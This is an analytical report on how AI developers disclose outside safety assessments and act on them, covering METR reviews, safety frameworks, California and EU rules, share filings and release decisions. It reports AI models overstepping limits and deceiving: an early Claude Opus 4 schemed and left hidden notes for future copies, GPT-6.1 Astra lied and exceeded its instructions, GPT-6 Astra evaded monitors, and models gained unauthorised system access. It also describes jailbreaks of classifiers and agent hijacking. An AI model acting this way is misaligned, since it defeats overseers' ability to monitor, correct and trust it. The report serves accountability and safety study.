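So far, Parliament has not been able to see the redacted material either. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

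The worry about helping competitors explains why Anthropic would not publish the evidence. It is a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence to a committee in private, since MPs do not train AI models. However, committees can leak, and a company cannot easily limit what happens to a document once Parliament has it. Mowshowitz, who was glad that Anthropic had allowed the investigation at all, thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

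### Four companies and one public report

METR agreed to different terms for the *Frontier Risk Report* it published in May 2026. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored those models. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

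The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. The terms were also better than those for the October review of Anthropic, which appeared five months later but was subject to a veto.

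METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. No company would have chosen to advertise that conclusion, so METR's freedom to write the text seems to have mattered.

The terms still left the companies considerable control. Any of them could have left without explanation before it approved the use of its private information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. The right to leave an unannounced review silently works like a veto, and it gives the most protection to the company with the worst results.

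The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. The statement at the top that no other redacted information was important to METR's conclusions therefore covers only those conclusions, and a reader with different questions might have found the missing details important.

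METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and many small decisions. It offered the silent exit for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

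METR stands by its conclusions, but warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Customers, insurers and regulators would often find comparisons between companies most useful, since a general warning about four companies puts little pressure on any one of them. But METR probably could not have persuaded all four to take part in a ranking. A voluntary assessor has to give up some of the detail in its findings to get access, and usually only the assessor knows how much it gave up.

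## What safety frameworks and regulatory filings say will follow a finding

Even an assessor who publishes every finding can't make a developer act on them. A duty to act usually comes from the developer's own safety framework or from a law. Anyone can work out from these texts whether a company has such a duty, but not whether the company fulfills it.

### How to read for a duty

How firmly a company has committed to act on a finding depends partly on the verb. A company that writes "we will delay the release" has made a promise, while one that writes "we may delay" or "we aim to delay" has not. It also matters who decides whether the condition for acting has been met. If the company promises to act when it concludes that a model is dangerous, an outsider reaching that conclusion first does not oblige the company to act. The commitment also depends on whether the text sets a deadline, what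 exceptions it allows, and who can rewrite it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits Anthropic to a full external review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". But Anthropic controls both conditions. A model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) judges whether the redactions are significant.

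The Trust can also demand a review at any time. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and generally elect most of the board, so this power is a real check on the executives, though an internal one.

The terms of a compulsory review are generous, but the review comes late. Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may criticise Anthropic's conduct as well as its argument. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the risk report and any decision about developing or releasing models, then send the report to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so the review could arrive 37 days after the board got the report.

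Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later. Reviewers must recommend ways to reduce the risk, but nothing obliges the company to adopt the recommendations or explain why it hasn't.

### Five frameworks compared

Other developers leave themselves at least as much discretion. The table below compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so each row gives the date of the version described.

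| Framework | Main thresholds | What should follow | Who decides | Outside assessment | How the duty can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models able to commit serious sabotage; automated research | Safeguards, security projects and risk reports; stricter measures are recommendations to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required in the case described above, or if the Trust asks | Most duties to delay depend on what rivals are doing |
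| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Optional | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A reviewed safety case before release, and for some research abilities before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies | Optional | Google may take account of whether other developers adopt similar rules |
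| Meta (February 2025) | Whether a model would enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Critical risk: stop development. High risk: no release until the risk falls | Senior leaders | Optional; outside experts help to identify threats | Risk is measured against what people can already do with other tools |
| xAI (August 2025) | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted requests; lying in half or more of the cases on a test of honesty | The model should stay below both limits when released | Company staff responsible for each risk | Optional | A danger that these tests miss triggers nothing |

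None of these versions obliges the company to act on an outside finding alone. The outsider has to persuade someone inside the company who can declare that a threshold has been crossed. An assessment may influence that person, but the company could ignore it without breaking its framework.

xAI's thresholds are the easiest for an outsider to check because they are numbers. They also show that a precise threshold can be a weak one, since a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. Anthropic and OpenAI describe abilities in words instead, which covers dangers that no existing test measures but leaves more to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading published when the April 2025 version came out, credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't set how confident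 OpenAI must be that they work, and so don't commit the company to much.

OpenAI can lower its requirements only if it confirms that a rival has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Meta does not need such a clause because it assesses how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a similar one from Meta adds less.

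Anthropic's clauses instead list the situations in which it will delay development and release. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

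That does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match any better precaution that a rival could show was affordable, but it would not have to delay. An outside warning would be most useful in a close race, because every company in it has a reason to hurry. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but this statement of intent does not oblige it to pause.

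### How Anthropic's duties changed

Anthropic's framework is the easiest to follow over time because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and given reasons for most of the changes.

| Version | Change | Effect on duties | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level | Starting point | |
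| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from a threshold; lengthened the testing interval from three months to as much as six | Looser | Fixed tests can miss new dangers, and the short interval rushed the work |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders | Smaller | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users |
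| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated its own plans from what the whole industry should do; added risk reports and external review | Less duty to hold back, more to disclose | If one company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request external reviews and approve reviewers | Larger | None in the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions; let it show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Mixed | Some evidence is too sensitive to share with a growing workforce |

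The February 2026 rewrite made the biggest difference. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied each level of capability to safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed the company to release a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. As an exception, if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", which it would judge for itself.

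Anthropic makes recommendations for the industry but now says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It sets out its own plans in a separate roadmap, whose goals it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". If Anthropic misses a target, it must explain itself in a risk report but does not have to stop work.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account published on the day of the rewrite, says he expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, the old promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought. That is a fair correction, but a company faces consequences when it has to withdraw a promise in public, and Anthropic need not face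 them again now that it has withdrawn this one.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, says the policy will probably influence Anthropic but contains little that would bind it. The commentary argues that readers have to trust the company because it "can change the contents at any time". The board must approve any change, in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can learn that a duty has been removed but cannot prevent its removal.

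Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) covered the company's decision to drop its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. This change is easy to misread because the old rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas "High" in the new framework describes what a model can do before them. A High model with strong safeguards might therefore have passed under either version, so the clause about rivals loosened the framework more clearly than dropping the rule did.

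### What a crossed threshold required

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed one of its own thresholds for AI research, which gives a rare chance to see what the text required. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities progressing at twice the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, so the yearly multiplier is squared. In the policy's example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

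The July version had narrowed this definition so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had been hard to define. Even under the narrower definition, the threshold was soon within reach.

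On November 2 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). On November 10 it said it had met the definition, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the November 10 statement is about the company's research as a whole.

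The difference matters for outside review because the compulsory review applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model, and so need not commission a review. A table earlier in the policy appears to promise more, since it lists risk reports "subject to external review" by a disinterested expert among Anthropic's plans for this threshold and does not mention redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, which suggests that the narrower rule applies.

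The other plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, and better tests of alignment and safeguards, but none of them is a pause. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead could apply to a highly capable model that it will "imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Few people would say the AI industry meets that condition in late 2026.

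Investors heard about the threshold sooner than the safety policy required. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its last one came out in August, so it could have waited until February 2027 to discuss the threshold. American securities law gives companies a reason to disclose sooner, because a company that sells shares using a registration statement with a material error or omission may have to compensate the buyers.

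### California's disclosure law

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it uses its assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much third-party evaluators were involved.

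SB 53 doesn't require a developer that used outside evaluators to publish their reports, and it creates few duties to act on a finding. But a developer has to follow the practices it describes in its framework, so a promise there to act on findings can become a legal duty. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

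This gives companies a reason to be careful about which promises they put in the legal document. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework as the legal document and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover both SB 53 and the European code, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep the documents separate, since the law defines catastrophic risk in its own way. Even so, readers should check which document contains a promise about outside review before assuming that California can enforce it.

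Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through California's public records law. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

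So far the public has learned little from the private reports, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The most instructive dispute of the first year was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classed as High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not think this one could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

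In this case, OpenAI wrote the clause, tested the model and decided what the clause meant, which shows how much a trigger's effect depends on who interprets it.

### The European code

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

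Under that chapter, a developer whose model might pose a systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm across the EU) must test it internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has searched early and openly for evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the lack of outside assessment should count against a release. None of the five company frameworks requires as much.

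The developer must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model's risk exceeds that level, the developer must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. But the developer writes and applies the criteria, so an evaluator's alarming report is only evidence for the developer to weigh.

A finding is harder for the developer to ignore because a regulator will also read it. By the time a model goes on the market, its developer must normally report the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include any available reports from the independent evaluators, or explain why there are none. The AI Office can then compare what the evaluators found with what the developer decided. The public gets at most a summary, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the AI Office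 makes that comparison.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to the value of those shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the most detailed example from a frontier developer. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). These page counts reflect how the lawyers worked more than which company's AI is more dangerous.

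In its share filing, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its August risk report rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models as low. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, while someone buying shares is exposed to whatever Anthropic and its competitors build for years afterwards. The filing's warning is also about what could happen, which is compatible with almost any probability.

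*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". METR had a similar worry about the risk report, doubting that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also warns that its models do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. These passages are more useful to someone judging a risk report than the line about humanity, because they are about how far to trust the evidence.

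A company has reason to find the risk acceptable in a risk report, because the report supports a decision to carry on, but it has a legal incentive to include warnings in a share filing. American courts often dismiss claims that a forecast misled investors if the forecast came with specific warnings, so these warnings act as a liability shield. The protection is weaker if a company describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. That may be why Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, as *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then changed system settings.

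The same warnings can hurt Anthropic elsewhere, and the nonprofits suing to halt frontier development have already cited one of them.

Anthropic's S-1 filing does not appear to make anything conditional on outside assessment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The safeguard Anthropic describes on the cover is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An investor could reasonably take comfort from the evaluators' presence, but should not assume that they can stop a release. The cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy.

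Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public. Much of what it would contain already belongs in a risk report. But investors can sue for their losses if their prospectus misleads them, and people who rely on a risk report usually can’t.

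## What developers did after receiving findings

A framework or a share filing shows what a developer has promised to do about a dangerous model. To see what developers have done, outsiders must match dated findings with the decisions that followed, and before 2025 companies published too little for that. Who made the finding also matters, because a company that drops a model when its own staff object might ignore the same objection from someone outside the company.

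### OpenAI's response to its own tests

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had promised to be a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that these problems appeared in internal testing.

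This is the clearest public case of a finding that stopped a release. OpenAI had a launch date and a commercial reason to keep it, so without the tests it would almost certainly have gone ahead with the release.

The decision hurt OpenAI less than it might have, though, because customers already had something new. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two related models the week before the cancellation. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. OpenAI also had a reason to look cautious, because its executives signed the White House Accord the day after the cancellation. But it confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, which suggests it wasn't seeking credit.

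OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later than it had intended, after pausing parts of its work on the model in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing down specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind the delay. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

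OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its framework then required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra, monitored the model's work for signs of misalignment and made new versions pass alignment tests before staff could use them. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations.

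Some of this would have happened without the Critical finding. OpenAI had already paused certain training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and begun strengthening the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. The finding probably lengthened the delay and made the safeguards stricter, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

OpenAI released Astra despite another adverse finding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI released it because other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. That may be right, but reassuring test results are harder to trust when a model is better at hiding its reasoning.

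In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research gave Anthropic advice as blunt as any that an outside assessor is publicly known to have given a developer. Anthropic had hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and then gave it a chance to do so dishonestly. Apollo found that this version strategically deceived people more than any other frontier model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

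Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, either publicly or internally, because it schemed so often. Apollo gave this advice although it did not think the model could cause a catastrophe and expected that most of its sabotage attempts would have failed in practice. The model was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Its own staff had seen mostly the same behaviour. They thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, a fault they had not yet corrected when Apollo tested it. Anthropic later reduced the problem, but had no results from Apollo for the finished model. It concluded from its own tests of similar situations that the finished model behaved roughly like models already in use.

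Anthropic would probably have corrected the fault without Apollo, since its own staff had found it. Apollo's report made the fault harder to dismiss, and publishing the advice exposed Anthropic to some embarrassing headlines. It is less clear whether Anthropic followed the advice. Apollo had objected to a version that Anthropic did not release, so the company did not strictly go against the advice. But only a second round of Apollo's tests, which Apollo already had, could have shown that the objection no longer applied.

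Apollo examined the model early enough for Anthropic to change it, as evaluators often ask to do. But each later change makes the original verdict less relevant, so anyone who commissions an early assessment needs to pay for a later one too.

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was unusually permanent, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded the weights. Before the release in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether an attacker could push it to the High level. METR and other outside reviewers examined the method.

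OpenAI limited the review to ways of drawing out the model's abilities and further tests it could run within 14 working days. Earlier guidelines had also covered safeguards. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count | Urgent ones adopted |
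|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Several urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI corrected faults in ProtocolQA that had inflated models' scores, and reran the test on all of them. It also added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, which made the retrained model a better test of the worst case. The corrections made models look less dangerous, while the added training data could have made gpt-oss look more dangerous, so METR's recommendations did not simply favor one conclusion.

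METR's remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI state clearly which results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it judged this from the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them, so neither METR nor the public knows which result would have stopped the release.

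*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, reports that the findings contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss. They suggested that the model would add only a little to the biological help available from other downloadable models. METR's review therefore improved the evidence OpenAI used, though METR could not advise on whether to release the model. OpenAI would probably have released it without the review.

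OpenAI also deserves some credit for publishing the recommendations it did not adopt, with its reasons, in an appendix to the model card.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Outside assessors are not always more alarmed than a developer's own staff. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

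OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on whether a model can attack hardened systems. If the company had wanted to avoid that label, it could have quoted Irregular's result. OpenAI's own experts found a more dangerous ability than Irregular did, perhaps because they gave the model more time or meant something different by "hardened". There is no sign that Irregular's findings changed the release.

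### Repairs after government tests

Government testers have the best record of findings that developers would probably have missed. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched that month and which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

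From May of that year, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the system and others by retraining its filters or enforcing its policies differently.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI access to the classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) guarding its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that falsely claimed a human had reviewed the content, and others that split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic made targeted improvements to its filters to counter the second kind. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different requests. It encoded harmful exchanges so that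 the classifiers missed them. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

A working attack is hard to dispute. The developer can run it, repair the fault and run it again, usually without delaying a launch. These repairs fit the worked example, in which the developer responded to an alarm by adding a safeguard but did not cancel the launch. A suspicion that a model has hidden goals is harder to prove, and such goals would be much more expensive to fix.

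Government tests can also go wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions during a UK AISI cyber test. UK AISI intended its agents to attack only simulated networks, but had not explicitly told them how they could use the internet. In one case, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible.

The American government has also forced a developer to act. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Newsday, a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had prompted the order. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards days after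 Anthropic announced the models.

The US government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Open Source For You's *Claude Models Restored As OpenAI Bends To Gated White House Previews* reports that stricter classifiers now redirected hazardous coding requests to older models. Only government-approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

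Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any developer. It still wanted governments to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a fair process set out in law. Because Anthropic resisted the order, the suspension would almost certainly not have happened without the order. It is less clear whether the suspension made anyone safer, since the government did not publish a test that Anthropic had failed and then passed.

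### Ten findings and what followed

These cases give ten findings with a known response or a known release.

| Who found it | Finding | Timing | What the developer did | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical cyber level | Weeks before release in September 2026 | Delayed the model and added safeguards | Partly |
| OpenAI's staff | GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors | Before the same release | Released it and disclosed the problem | Yes |
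| OpenAI's staff | GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and exceeded its instructions | Before a release planned for October 2026 | Cancelled the release | No |
| Apollo Research | An early Claude Opus 4 schemed at a high rate | Before release in May 2025 | Corrected much of the behaviour; did not have Apollo retest it | Probably |
| METR | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had gaps | Before release in August 2025 | Improved the tests, then released the model | The release, probably; some improvements, no |
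| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra was much better at cyberattacks | Before release in September 2026 | Nothing beyond its response to its own tests | Yes |
| CAISI | An attacker could take control of ChatGPT agent | The month of its release, July 2025 | Repaired the flaws within a business day | Probably not so soon |
| UK AISI | OpenAI's biological safeguards had weaknesses | From May 2025, before and after releases | Repaired some of them | Some of it |
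| CAISI and UK AISI | Attackers could get past Anthropic's classifiers | During 2025 | Repaired flaws and redesigned part of the system | Probably not in the same form |
| Amazon's researchers | Users could get past Fable 5's safeguards | Days after the announcement in June 2026 | Suspended two models under a government order, then tightened classifiers | No |

Developers held back or withdrew models in three of the ten cases. OpenAI's own tests led to two, and the third needed a government order. No outside assessment in the table stopped a release by itself. Outside findings mostly changed safeguards or later tests, much as METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly changed the company's written arguments.

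A developer that releases a model on schedule after an outside evaluation has not necessarily ignored the findings. Staff test a model for months before most outsiders see it, so they have more chances to find a reason to stop. By the time an evaluator arrives, the company may already have fixed the faults that would have justified a delay. If outsiders find something new, adding a safeguard is often a better response than cancelling the release.

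The sample is also small and uneven. Seven of the ten cases involve OpenAI and three involve Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI may have acted on outside findings too, but they have published less information about it.

### Too little time and missing documents

An assessor needs enough time to find a fault, and the developer needs time to fix it. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release had been given six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

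Automation helps with existing tests, but it helps less when a test turns out to be faulty, as OpenAI found with ExploitBench and ProtocolQA. Somebody has to notice the fault and build a replacement, so a team with only a few days will usually have to trust the old test. Studies that recruit novices and watch them work in a laboratory take even longer.

Some evaluators now get more time. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, and a few outside assessments last more than 20 working days. Other evaluators still get less than a week, or no access before release. When the window is shortest, the developer has time to adjust a filter but not to retrain the model.

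Publication has sped up as well. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published their joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after its release. In September 2026, OpenAI included Irregular's results in the system card on Astra's launch day. But METR's account of the gpt-oss review appeared more than two months after the model's release, so the first people deciding whether to use the model did not have it.

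Developers sometimes publish a model card late or not at all, and Fortune (2025) noted that critics had faulted both Google and OpenAI for this. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. The companies may have tested all of these models carefully, but nobody outside could compare the results with the decision to release. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made such delays and omissions riskier for large developers.

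### What companies leave out

Companies are more likely to publicise a finding if they acted on it. Both accounts of repairs after the government tests come from the developers, who chose which examples to describe. In a hypothetical case, outside assessors deliver 40 serious findings and developers act on 20. If 12 of those 20 become public but only 2 of the 20 they ignored do, the public will see 14 findings and conclude that developers act on 86% of serious findings.

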